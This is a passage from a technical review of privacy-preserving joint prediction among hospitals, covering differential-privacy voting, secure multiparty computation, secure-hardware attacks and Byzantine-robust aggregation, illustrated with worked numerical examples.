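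Another version used less of the privacy budget on the printed characters by skipping cases where the student already agreed with the models. It reached 73.2% accuracy at ε = 0.84. Hospital A could likewise use the other hospitals' privacy budget mainly on cases where its own model is unsure.

The lower ε depends on how the parties voted, so it is also private information. A very low value reveals that the hospitals nearly always agreed. Papernot and colleagues add noise to the value before publishing it, which raises it by less than half. Five hospitals using σ = 7 would get no reduction in ε, because the reduction applies only when the noise is very unlikely to change the winner, and with these settings the noise overturns even a unanimous vote 31% of the time.

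### Whose data the guarantee covers

PATE's analysis makes no assumption about how the models work, so it allows for a change to one record completely changing the vote of the model trained on it. Changing all of that model's records can't do more than that. With one vote per party, the same ε therefore covers a hospital's entire dataset, including facts about the group, such as the share of C's patients who die. This is more protection than most patients need, and it is why each vote needs so much noise to hide it.

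A hospital can trade some of this protection for accuracy by dividing its patients into separate groups, training a model on each and casting one vote per model. If each of the five hospitals casts ten votes, a 4 to 1 split between hospitals becomes roughly 40 to 10, and noise of σ = 7 reverses the result only about once in 800 answers. Each answer has an ε of 1.1 for any single patient but 12.7 for a whole hospital, because all ten of its votes could change. The guarantee therefore gives almost no protection to facts about a hospital's patients as a group.

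Splitting also leaves each model with fewer records, and the vote makes up for only part of the lost accuracy, as it did with the 250 digit models. A large hospital like D can split its patients into many groups, but a small one like A may not have enough patients for ten.

All of a patient's records must go to the same model, which a hospital can arrange for its own patients. But a patient treated at both B and C can change two votes, which has the same effect as halving σ. For that patient, 550 answers at σ = 40 give an ε of 10.1 instead of 4.7. The hospitals can double the noise or link their records to find the patients they share, though linking discloses some of what they wanted to keep secret. If they do neither, they should report the higher ε.

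### Noise in the training instead

A hospital can also add noise while it trains its model. In the most common method, DP-SGD, the hospital calculates how each record would change the parameters, limits the size of each change, averages the changes over a batch and adds noise to the average. In *loss perturbation*, which works for simpler models, it adds a random term to the error that training minimises. In either case the finished model is private, and its answers use up no more of the privacy budget.

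*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) compares adding noise during training with adding noise to the answers. The first tests used linear models on handwritten digits, with 256 models voting and ε = 1. With δ = 0, noisy voting was more accurate for up to about 80 answers, and loss perturbation was more accurate beyond that. With δ = 10⁻⁵, voting was never more accurate. On CIFAR-10, with 16 neural networks voting, DP-SGD became more accurate than voting after about 5 answers. Even at ε = 5, the better method on CIFAR-10 was at least 30% less accurate than a model without privacy.

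The comparison was somewhat unfair to voting because Van der Maaten and Hannun counted the same privacy loss for every answer, however strongly the models agreed. They suggest that PATE's accounting could improve the result. Voting did relatively well when there were few training records, and it was the only method they tested that works with any kind of model, including decision trees.

For the five hospitals, adding noise during training is probably the better choice. Each hospital protects its own patients, so the number of hospitals doesn't matter, and the noise shrinks relative to the data as a hospital's records increase. Loss perturbation also did better with fewer measurements per record, and length-of-stay records are short. The hospitals can exchange soft answers or exact forecasts, and they don't have to trust anyone to add noise to a vote. For a patient treated at both B and C,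 the privacy bound is the sum of the two hospitals' ε values.

But the hospitals have to retrain their models, and the guarantee no longer covers facts about a whole hospital. Private training also limits what a model can learn from a handful of records, so accuracy will tend to drop most for unusual patients, the ones A most wants to ask about. Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Private Everlasting Prediction* that some tasks can't be learned well without memorising part of the training data. A system that releases only protected answers can memorise that data.

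### Answering without a limit

Naor and colleagues also asked whether a system could answer queries forever on a fixed privacy budget. They prove that a system relying only on its original records would need as many records as private training. For some tasks, that is far more than ordinary training needs. A rule such as "predict readmission above a certain age" takes only a few records to learn without privacy. With differential privacy, the number of records needed grows with the number of possible cut-offs, and no finite number is enough if the cut-off can be any real number.

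Their system therefore also learns from the queries. In each round, it splits its labelled records into groups, trains a model on each group and answers queries by noisy vote, using its privacy budget mainly on close votes. At the end of the round, it labels the queries it has received and trains only on them in the next round, which has more data than the last. Because a query can affect later answers to other people, the privacy guarantee covers the queries as well as the original records.

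The number of records needed at the start grows with the square of the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases to which the possible rules can assign every combination of labels. For the age rule, it is 1. The privacy guarantee holds for any queries, but the answers are accurate only if the queries resemble the original records. This makes the system a poor fit for hospital A, which asks mainly about patients unlike its usual ones. The general method is also too slow to run for most kinds of rule.

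*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) drops the assumption that queries resemble the records. With ordinary privacy accounting, the number of records needed for $T$ answers grows with $\sqrt{T}$. Yan reduces this to a power of $\log T$. When a vote is close, the system picks a label at random and excludes every rule that disagrees with it. Each choice has an even chance of removing at least half of the remaining ways to label the queries. After a number of close votes that grows only with $\log T$, the remaining rules agree on every query, and later answers add almost no privacy loss.

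Yan's result matters more for theory than for hospitals. The number of records needed grows with $(\log T)^{3.5}$, where $T$ is the number of answers. Ignoring constants, this falls below $\sqrt{T}$ only after about two billion answers. The number of records also grows with the 3.5th power of the VC dimension, while the older bound grows linearly. The proof assumes that the asker fixes all the queries in advance. If the asker can adapt them to earlier answers, the result covers only rules that separate the two labels with a straight line or its equivalent in higher dimensions.

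### Generating text privately

A language model uses up its privacy budget much faster than a classifier, because every token it writes is a separate answer based on private data. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) describes earlier systems that address this by relying on a public model. SubMix trains several models on separate parts of the private text and mixes their predictions with the public model's, giving the private models more weight where they agree. PMixED moves each private model's probabilities towards the public model's until they differ by no more than a set amount, then averages them. When PMixED spreads a fixed budget over more tokens, the private models contribute less to each one.

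Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own method, from September 2026, uses a different guarantee called *PAC privacy* (for "probably approximately correct"). It builds on Zhu and colleagues' method for classifiers. The owner of a pool of records forms 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset. The owner then secretly picks one subset at random, and its model becomes the real one. For every token:

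1. The public model proposes its 200 likeliest tokens.
2. Each of the 128 models votes for one of them.
3. If all the votes agree, the system releases that token without noise.
4. Otherwise, the system adds noise to the real model's vote and releases the token that comes out on top. The amount of noise depends on how much the 128 models disagree and on what an attacker could have worked out from earlier tokens.

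The guarantee limits the *mutual information* between the secret choice of subset and everything released, which measures how much the output tells an observer about the choice on average. If the total is at most $B$, an attacker who starts with an even chance of guessing whether a record is in the chosen subset can be right with probability $p$ only if

$$\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) \le B.$$

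With a limit of 2⁻³² per token, $B$ is 0.00023 for a million tokens, and $p$ is at most 51.08%. Zhu and colleagues reached the same upper bound on $p$ for a million classifications, with 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The text experiments used GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and about 2,000 Wikipedia articles that stood in for private text. The public model predicted the next token correctly 38.2% of the time, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on all the articles and 42.4% for the private system. Without noise, the private system would have reached 42.8%, so most of the loss came from training each model on only half of the articles. The 128 models all voted for the same token in 83% of positions.

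With membership inference capped at 73% for both systems, the PAC-private system kept 98% of its models' gain over the public model at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% of its own models' gain at 100 tokens and at most 3% at a million. The collection was too small to test PMixED with the 80 models its developers used, so the comparison used at most 32.

The two systems protect different things, though. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output, whatever the dataset. PAC privacy hides only which half of the pool the owner picked, and it assumes an attacker may know the whole pool. If the pool is a hospital's patient notes, PAC privacy doesn't hide that a patient is in it, which is what the patient wants hidden. PAC privacy's limit is also an average, so rare outputs can reveal much more.

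The system may be so accurate under such a strict limit because its output depends heavily on the pool and hardly at all on the real model's vote. At 2⁻³² per token, the noise typically has a standard deviation of about 21,000, while a vote counts for 1. Where the models disagree, the system therefore chooses almost at random among the tokens that received any votes. If 127 models vote for one token and one model votes for another, each comes out about half the time.

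Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested this with a planted token that exactly 64 of the models had memorised. Without noise, an observer could tell almost perfectly whether the real model was one of the 64. At a limit of 2⁻¹⁶ per token, the observer could no longer tell, but the planted token still came out about half the time, whether or not the real model had memorised it. If the token were a detail from a patient's note, a reader would see it about half the time. Differential privacy with a small ε and δ for the whole pool would prevent this if the token hardly ever appeared when the note wasn't in the pool.

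A hospital that adapts a language model to its notes should therefore use differential privacy, either in training or through a system like PMixED, and accept the loss of accuracy. The PAC-private method suits an owner whose pool is publicly known and who only wants to hide which of its records the model trained on. It also needs one owner to build the overlapping subsets, so the five hospitals couldn't use it together without pooling their notes.

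## Computing the joint answer without showing queries, models or votes

Noise limits what the answers reveal about past patients, but hospital B still reads the record of A's patient, and in ordinary noisy voting a coordinator still reads every vote. Cryptography lets the hospitals run their models on a record that none of them can read, add up the votes without anyone seeing them, and reveal only the result. Adding up forecasts this way takes almost no time, but running a large language model can take minutes per token.

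### Splitting numbers into shares

*Additive secret sharing* splits a number into random pieces that individually reveal nothing about it. The arithmetic is *modulo* a fixed number, here 23, so counting starts again at 0 after 22, and 25 becomes 2.

Suppose D forecasts a stay of 7 days. D draws two random numbers between 0 and 22, say 5 and 12, and picks a third so that all three add up to 7 modulo 23. The third is 13, because 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23. D sends one of these shares to each of three computers, run by different hospitals. C splits its forecast of 10 days into 20, 3 and 10 and sends them out the same way. Each computer then adds the two shares it holds.

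| | First computer | Second computer | Third computer | Sum modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's forecast | 5 | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| C's forecast | 20 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 2 | 15 | 0 | 17 |

The computers publish only their totals, which add up to 17, so the average forecast is 8.5 days. No computer held either forecast. If two of them compare D's shares of 5 and 12, they learn nothing about D's forecast, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 22 and every forecast fits equally well. All three could recover the forecast by combining their shares.

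The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 23, for example, a total of 25 would come out as 2. Real systems use a very large modulus and turn decimals into whole numbers before computing. PRICURE, Jarin's system for several model owners, keeps two decimals, so 6.5 days becomes 650.

### Why sums are cheap and comparisons dear

The computers sent each other nothing while they added, and they also don't need to communicate to multiply by a number everyone knows, such as a trust weight. For example, doubling D's shares gives 10, 1 and 3, which add up to 14.

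Multiplying two secrets takes some preparation. If each computer simply multiplied its own shares, the result would miss terms such as the first computer's share of one number times the second computer's share of the other. The usual remedy is a *Beaver triple*. The computers start with shares of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and of their product $c$, none of which any computer knows. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they reveal $x - a$ and $y - b$, which look random, and then use

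$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b).$$

With $x = 3$, $y = 4$, $a = 5$, $b = 2$ and $c = 10$, this gives 10 − 4 + 10 − 4 = 12. The right-hand side uses only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so one exchange of messages is enough. All the multiplications in one layer of a neural network can share that exchange.

Comparisons are much harder because shares don't keep the order of the numbers. In the table, two of the shares of 10 are smaller than the matching shares of 7. The computers have to work out shares of the binary digits and compare those, so numbers with more digits take more rounds of messages. Neural networks compare numbers constantly because their most common non-linear step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0, which takes one comparison per number. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is even harder because the protocol has to approximate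 it over many rounds.

When Seo and colleagues timed the last step of a joint prediction under secret sharing, averaging soft answers took 174 milliseconds and a hard vote took 417.

### Three other tools

*Homomorphic encryption* lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A encrypts its patient's age and heart-failure status and sends them to B. B multiplies the encrypted values by its own parameters, adds the results and returns an encrypted forecast, which only A can decrypt. This works well for a formula like the one for length of stay, which contains only sums and multiplications by numbers B knows. Neural networks are slower because B has to replace every comparison with a polynomial, which requires multiplying encrypted numbers together. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of these multiplications before B has to refresh it, which is slow.

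*Garbled circuits* let two parties compute any function they can write as a circuit of logic gates. B, the garbler, gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, B uses these labels to encrypt the four rows of the truth table, then shuffles the encrypted rows. A holds one label per input and can decrypt only one row, which contains the label for the gate's output. A gets the labels for its inputs through *oblivious transfer*, a protocol in which B offers two items and A takes one without B learning which. Garbled circuits handle comparisons well and need few rounds of messages, but the messages are large.

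*Secure hardware*, also called a trusted execution environment, uses a special processor in place of most of the mathematics. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. It also signs a report, or *attestation*, about the software it is running, which A can check before sending a record. Programs run at close to normal speed.

| Tool | What a hospital has to trust | What slows it down |
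|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | At least one of the other computers keeps its shares to itself (in some versions, most of them must) | Waiting for messages |
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption scheme, and the answering party to do the agreed calculation | Calculation |
| Garbled circuits | The other party to build the agreed circuit | Volume of data |
| Secure hardware | The manufacturer, its signing keys and anyone who can touch the machine | Very little |

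The basic versions of the three cryptographic tools assume honest-but-curious parties. Versions that withstand malicious ones exist but cost more.

### CaPC, step by step

CaPC, by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, combines the three cryptographic tools with noisy voting. If A asks B, C, D and E whether its patient will return within 30 days, it works like this:

1. A encrypts the patient's record and sends it to the other four hospitals. Each of them runs its model on the encrypted record, in a protocol that mixes homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. B ends up with its own model's scores for the two labels, but only A could decrypt them.
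2. B subtracts a random number from each encrypted score and sends the result to A. A decrypts it and sees only random-looking numbers.
3. A and B run a garbled circuit that puts the random numbers back, finds the higher score and turns it into a vote, (1, 0) for "not readmitted" or (0, 1) for "readmitted". The circuit splits the vote into two shares and gives one to each hospital. A does the same with C, D and E.
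4. The four answering hospitals send their shares to the privacy guardian, the helper that adds the noise. The guardian adds up the shares and adds noise to the totals. A adds up its own shares.
5. A and the guardian run another garbled circuit, which combines their totals and tells A the winning label. The guardian learns nothing.

Suppose A's shares add up to (9, 20) and the guardian's to (15, 6), again modulo 23. Together they make (1, 3), or one vote for "not readmitted" and three for "readmitted". If the guardian adds noise of 1 to the "not readmitted" total and 0 to the other, the count becomes (2, 3), and A sees only the word "readmitted". (Real noise would be far larger.)

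Each vote is split into two shares, one held by A and one by the guardian. If A and the guardian compare shares, A can read every hospital's vote without noise, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume that the guardian colludes with nobody. The five hospitals would need a guardian from outside the group with no interest in the outcome, which may be hard to find. The software that Choquette-Choo and colleagues used also leaks some details of each model's architecture, such as which non-linear steps it uses.

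### What CaPC's tests found

In the tests, three of the parties each sent the others about 550 queries for labels, then retrained their own models with the labels they received. Their accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points with 50 parties on CIFAR-10, and by 1.9 points with 250 parties on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

On SVHN, the guardian used noise with σ = 40, and ε was 2, so an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right can be right at most 88% of the time. On CIFAR-10, where the gain was larger, σ was 7 and ε was 20, which guarantees practically no protection for the training data. Each asker had its own privacy budget, so if the three compared their labels, the total ε on SVHN could be as high as 6.

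Gains were larger when some classes were rare. When the parties had 80% fewer CIFAR-10 pictures of horses, ships and trucks, the average accuracy across classes rose by up to 9.9 points. Most of this gain came from the extra labels. Choosing the cases the asker's model was least certain about, instead of random ones, added only 0.8 points.

In a separate test on SVHN, the parties divided a fixed amount of data among more and more of them:

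| Parties | Accuracy gained | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.6 points | 3.5 |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 3.3 |
| 250 | 2.4 points | 2.6 |
| 300 | 3.1 points | 2.4 |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 1.9 |

More votes leave room for more noise, but each party also has fewer records of its own, so part of the larger gain reflects a weaker starting point. Choquette-Choo and colleagues say they would like the method to work with fewer than 50 parties. Five hospitals are far below that number, even if each splits its patients and casts several votes.

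Encryption made the models 100 to 1,000 times slower. For a small digit-reading network, running one model on one encrypted picture took 14 seconds at the lowest security setting and 29 at the next. Turning the scores into shared votes took 0.12 seconds, and finding the winner with the guardian took 0.03. Hiding the query from the model's owner therefore takes almost all the time, and hiding the votes adds very little.

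### Drawing the noise without a trusted helper

A group that can't find a guardian can generate the noise itself. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) compares the ways to do this when parties train a model together, and the same choices arise when parties combine votes.

The least demanding method is for each party to add part of the noise. If the total needs a variance of σ², each of five hospitals adds noise with a variance of σ²/5. But colluding hospitals know their own parts and can subtract them. To withstand $t$ colluders among $n$ parties, each party has to add noise with a variance of at least σ²/(n − t). If any four of the five hospitals might collude, each must add the full σ², which makes the standard deviation of the total noise 2.2 times as large. That is too much noise for five hospitals, since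 even the ordinary amount already obscures their votes.

The hospitals could also draw the noise jointly under secret sharing, so that nobody knows it or can subtract it. In Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann's tests on a local network, this took 2.9 seconds, against 5 milliseconds for separate parts. On a slower, long-distance network it took 19 seconds with three parties and an honest majority, and 107 seconds with a protocol that protects each of two parties even if the other cheats. Some kinds of noise took far longer. The standard methods for drawing whole-number noise repeat until a draw succeeds, and the number of repeats would reveal something about the noise, so the protocol must always run the maximum number.

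PRICURE requires the hospitals to trust its helper, an aggregator, with their individual answers, which CaPC's guardian never sees. Each hospital splits its model's parameters between two computers, and A splits its query between the same two. The computers calculate shares of each model's answer and send them to the aggregator, which reconstructs the answers, takes the vote and adds noise. With 50 model owners, classifying one digit took 773 seconds on two processors, against 0.025 seconds without protection.

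In one of Jarin's tests, which closely matches the hospitals' task, models used MIMIC records to predict which of four ranges an intensive-care patient's length of stay would fall into. With 40 owners, PRICURE was right 76.6% of the time at a reported ε of 0.05. That accuracy looks too high for this ε. The Laplace noise would have a scale of 20 votes, so with four labels, even a label that received all 40 votes would win only 72% of the time. The system probably added less noise than the stated guarantee requires.

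### How long FedSEI takes

FedSEI, the system Seo and colleagues built in 2026, needs no helper. Each hospital splits its model into shares, keeps one and gives one to each of the other participating hospitals. A splits its query the same way. The hospitals then run all the models on shares, average the answers and send A the shares of the result. Because B holds one share of its own model, the other four can't reconstruct that model, even if they all collude. But if one hospital's system fails, nobody gets an answer.

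The tests ran all the parties on one laptop, so the times include no network delay. A small image network with about a million parameters took 0.5 milliseconds without protection, 0.47 seconds with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five. The kind of calculation affected these times more than the size of the model did. With five parties, a simpler network that had three-quarters as many parameters but no comparison-heavy image layers took 0.27 seconds.

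Distance adds much more. Seo and colleagues put three parties in different data centres and had them run three models for one query:

| Location of the three parties | Message there and back | Small image network | ResNet-18, a larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 1 s | 19 s |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6 to 32 ms | 28 s | 131 s |
| Seoul and Stockholm | about 250 ms | 218 s | 933 s |
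| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170 to 295 ms | 263 s | 1,086 s |

For a single small model, the times within Stockholm and between Seoul and Stockholm are both consistent with about 290 round trips per query. Faster processors can't shorten the time messages spend in transit. Hospitals with a 10-millisecond round trip would wait about 3 seconds per query for each model, which is fine for a length-of-stay forecast. For a larger network on medical images, A would probably send its queries overnight.

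### Uneven data and equal pay

Hiding every answer also makes it harder to tell which models to rely on. Seo and colleagues tested this with five parties on CIFAR-10, using unprotected copies of the models to measure accuracy.

| How the classes were spread over the parties | Best single model | Average of soft answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unevenly | 40.5% | 28.6% |
| Very unevenly | 41.7% | 42.5% |
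| Somewhat unevenly | 41.5% | 57.3% |
| Evenly | 58.0% | 61.8% |

In the extreme case, most models had not been trained on most of the classes but could still make confident predictions about them, so they outvoted the model trained on the right class. The 28.6% varied a lot between runs, and a typical single model scored only 23.7%. Picking the best model would also have required labelled test cases. Averaging worked better for three parties with medical images, even when their data was extremely uneven. It raised accuracy on abdominal organ scans from 54% for the best single model to 71%, and giving more weight to confident models raised it to 75%.

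FedSEI also pays the participants. The asking party deposits a fee with a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which releases it once every computing party has signed that the job is complete. Every computing party gets the same amount, because nobody can see whose model helped. The researchers tried paying more to parties whose models were confident or agreed with the joint answer. When the data were very uneven, these rules could match accuracy-based payments less closely than the equal split did. Unequal payments could also reveal over time what each hospital specialises in. However, the equal split does little to attract a strong hospital like D.

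The asker has to trigger the payment, so it could refuse after receiving its answer. Seo and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit larger than the fee and returning the surplus on completion.

### What language models cost

Encryption is still too slow for ordinary use with language models. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems that run such models on hidden inputs and estimated a slowdown of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They projected published times for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to models with 70 billion.

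| Method | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with keys that a dealer prepares in advance | 23 to 38 s, not counting the preparation | 2 minutes |
| Three parties with secret sharing | 164 s | 27 minutes |
| Two parties, homomorphic encryption and secret sharing | 832 s | 2.3 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption alone | 52 s, if 32 queries share the work | 8 minutes |

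At 164 seconds per token, a reply of 100 tokens takes about four and a half hours. The method in the top row looks fast, but the dealer must deliver 255 to 419 GB of keys for every query. The rows can't be compared fairly because the systems differ in hardware, in what their figures include and in what they protect. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems and found only one pair with directly comparable results.

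Running a language model under encryption takes most of its time in non-linear steps such as softmax, because the weight multiplications that dominate ordinary computation are comparatively fast. Many systems therefore replace the non-linear steps with simpler approximations, so part of the reported speed-up comes from changing the model. The largest model run with full cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024, while the largest public models have more than a trillion.

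Progress on smaller models has been quick. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, which runs Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters under homomorphic encryption. One pass over a 128-token input took 366 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor, 4.5 times faster than an earlier design on the same hardware. Themis hides the text of the question but not its length. It treats the model's parameters as public, so it would suit a hospital that wants to ask a public model about a confidential note, but it was not designed to protect a private model.

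Faster schemes that shuffle or split a model's internal numbers without real encryption are risky. Das and colleagues cite attacks that recovered model weights despite shuffling and attacks that reconstructed inputs from intermediate values. CE-FI's 256 numbers are also intermediate values, so the failed attack in its own tests is weak evidence that CE-FI is secure.

### Attacks on secure hardware

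Secure hardware avoids most of these delays, which makes it the obvious choice for large models, but recent attacks have undermined the trust it requires. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology in AMD's server processors, cites three that need access to the machine's memory hardware. Two of them, BadRAM (2025) and Battering RAM (2026), use *memory aliasing*, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then reach data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. Battering RAM uses a cheap device between the processor and the memory to create the aliases while the machine is running, so a check at start-up doesn't find them.

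TEE.fail, also from 2026, reads the encrypted traffic to newer DDR5 memory. Patterns in that traffic were enough to extract a key that Intel's TDX system uses to certify machines, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). TEE.fail also got round a protection in AMD's system that hides encrypted memory from outsiders. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes an attack that needs only software, not physical access. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside AMD's Milan chips and extracted the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys.

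The attestation is A's only evidence that a machine is secure. Someone with a stolen signing key could sign a report that an ordinary machine is a secure one, and A would send that machine the patient's record. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that Intel manages the attestation key centrally, while each AMD chip carries its own key from the factory.

Cloud customers may consider physical attacks far-fetched because the cloud company has little reason to open its own servers. The risk is greater among hospitals, because if B hosts the machine, one of the parties that A wants to keep from reading the record has physical access to it. An outside host with nothing to gain from the data would be safer, but the hospitals should still use only machines with current security updates.

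### What the result still reveals

None of these tools changes what the result reveals. In the first example, C can still subtract its own forecast from the total of 17 and learn D's. In PRICURE's tests, a membership attack that used only the final answers on length of stay was right 61% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Secret sharing alone would not have lowered that figure, but adding noise cut it to 52%.

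Encrypting the queries removes some protection too, because a hospital can no longer refuse those that closely match its own patients' records. It also loses the chance to notice a series of made-up cases meant to copy its model.

The five hospitals therefore need both kinds of protection. If their length-of-stay models are simple formulas, encryption is easier, because homomorphic encryption can evaluate them without any comparisons while hiding A's query. If each hospital also adds noise during training, the group needs no guardian. Neither measure protects the formulas, which someone can copy with three queries, so a hospital that considers its formula a trade secret should not answer encrypted queries about it.

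## Guarding against wrong and dishonest answers

Even if encryption and noise keep every query and vote secret, A still gets a bad forecast when some of the answers are wrong. E's model may break after a software update and return 90 days for every patient. B may compete with A for heart patients and want A to plan badly. An intruder may have taken over C's server. D may skip running its model and reply with its average length of stay. Payments can change what B and D do, but they can't repair a model or remove an intruder, so A also needs a way of combining answers that tolerates a few false ones.

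Trust weights don't guard against dishonest answers, because they reflect how well a model did on past patients. A hospital that has answered well for a year can still send a false answer tomorrow. Dhasade and colleagues therefore allow a different, unknown group of parties to be corrupt for every query, as long as the group always includes fewer than half of them. A corrupt party, which researchers call *Byzantine*, may send anything.

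### Averages that tolerate false answers

Suppose four hospitals put a patient's chance of readmission at 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, and a fifth falsely answers 0. The plain average is 0.50, while the four honest answers average 0.625. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, which gives 0.60. But if two hospitals answer 0 and the others answer 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, trimming removes only one of the zeros, and the result is 0.42.

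The *median*, the middle answer, is 0.60 in both cases. As long as fewer than half of the answers are false, it lies between the lowest and highest honest answers, but false answers can still move it within that range. If the two dishonest hospitals answer 1 instead of 0, it rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

Forecasts of length of stay need this protection more than forecasts of readmission do, because a false number of days can be any size, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A single answer of 1,000 days would raise the plain average of the five forecasts to more than 200 days.

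The effect of false answers depends on their share of the answers that arrive. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes this point about joint training in which some parties skip rounds. If two of the five hospitals answer 0 and an honest hospital's system is down, the answers might be 0.70, 0.65, 0 and 0, with a median of 0.33. A should therefore require a minimum number of answers before it uses the result.

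The drawback of these rules is that they discount an honest specialist's answer just as they would a false one. In the earlier example of elderly patients who live alone, A and B put the chance of readmission at 0.3 and E, correctly, at 0.95. The plain average, 0.52, still predicts readmission, but the median, 0.3, does not. The asker could instead judge answers against data it trusts. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes FLTrust, a rule for joint training that gives more weight to updates that agree with a reference from the server's own small, trusted dataset. A could use its past patients in the same way, but only to judge answers about the kinds of patient it has treated.

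### Robust rules with only a few hospitals

Most tests of robust rules use dozens of parties of equal size. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) instead reports more than 54,000 training runs on three medical datasets from four to six real hospitals or regions. The rules combined parameter updates, but most of the lessons also apply to combining answers.

Some rules need more parties than such groups have. *Krum* picks the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours, and it needs at least $2f + 3$ parties to tolerate $f$ false updates. *Bulyan*, which combines Krum with trimming, needs at least $4f + 3$. Five hospitals could therefore use Krum against one false update, but not Bulyan, which would need at least seven.

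Weighting by size can give one hospital control of the result. In Malkani's tests, one centre held 53.4% of the skin images, so a weighted median returned that centre's update. Trust weights can have the same effect. In the earlier example, C obtained a weight of 0.91 by exaggerating its self-trust, so a weighted median would be C's own forecast of 9 days. If the hospitals keep trust weights, they should cap each one well below a half.

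Malkani also separated the effect of the false updates from the effect of losing the attacker's honest data, by comparing each run with an identical one that left the attacking hospital out. When the largest skin centre attacked, the rules that counted all hospitals equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 points of accuracy from the missing data and another 2.3 to 3.8 from the false updates. Under the weighted versions of the median and two similar rules, the false updates lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points.

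The unweighted rules consistently discounted whichever hospital had the most unusual updates, even when it was honest. In the heart disease data, this was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the records. In the other two datasets, the rules tended to discount the larger hospitals.

### When a nearly correct average picks the wrong label

A small error in a probability can change the predicted label, whereas a small error in a length-of-stay forecast does little harm. Dhasade and colleagues show this with three answers over three labels: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and, for instance, (0.50, 0.44, 0.06). The average of these answers is (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), so the first label wins. A robust average of (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) would be off by at most 0.02 on any label but would pick the second.

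They also prove when a trimmed mean is safe. With $f$ corrupt parties out of $n$, it picks the same label as the plain average of the uncorrupted answers whenever

$$\text{margin} \ge 2\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}} + \frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f}\right).$$

The margin is the gap between the two most likely labels in the uncorrupted average. σ is the standard deviation of the parties' uncorrupted answers on the label where they disagree most.

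With five hospitals and one false answer, the theorem requires a margin of at least 4.65σ. If the honest answers would be 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, then σ is 0.07 and the required margin is 0.33, but the actual margin is only 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, although no single false answer could push the trimmed mean below 0.55. With two false answers, the required margin would be 17σ, or 1.21 in this example, which is impossible. The bound is too cautious for a group this small, but it does show that the dangerous cases are those where the honest parties disagree and the two leading labels are close.

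### An aggregator trained against attacks

Dhasade and colleagues also trained a neural network to combine the answers. One small network turns each party's answer into a list of numbers, the system averages the lists, and a second network turns the average into a label. During training, the server repeatedly picks a few parties at random, alters their answers step by step to make the result as wrong as possible, and adjusts the network to give the right label anyway. The order of the parties doesn't matter because their lists are averaged, so there are 2,380 possible groups of four corrupt parties out of 17. Training samples only some of them. When the system is in use, it replaces the plain average with a trimmed mean.

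In the main tests, four of the 17 parties were corrupt, and the mix of classes in the data varied from party to party. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks.

| How the server combines the answers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.6% | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Median | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
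| Trained network with trimmed mean | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |

The median and the trimmed mean did hardly better than the plain average here. In the most damaging attacks, the corrupt parties know how the server combines answers and choose theirs to exploit it, and the honest parties disagree enough for this to work. Against weaker attacks, the median could be less accurate than the plain average. When the corrupt parties reversed their models' scores, the plain average was right 78.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 and the median 65.8%, because the median discards so much information from the honest parties.

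The trained network needs labelled cases, so in these tests the server kept 10% of the training data. The five hospitals have no shared labelled set. A median or trimmed mean would protect them mainly against broken models and crude lies, and would take almost no extra work.

### Removing outliers that nobody can see

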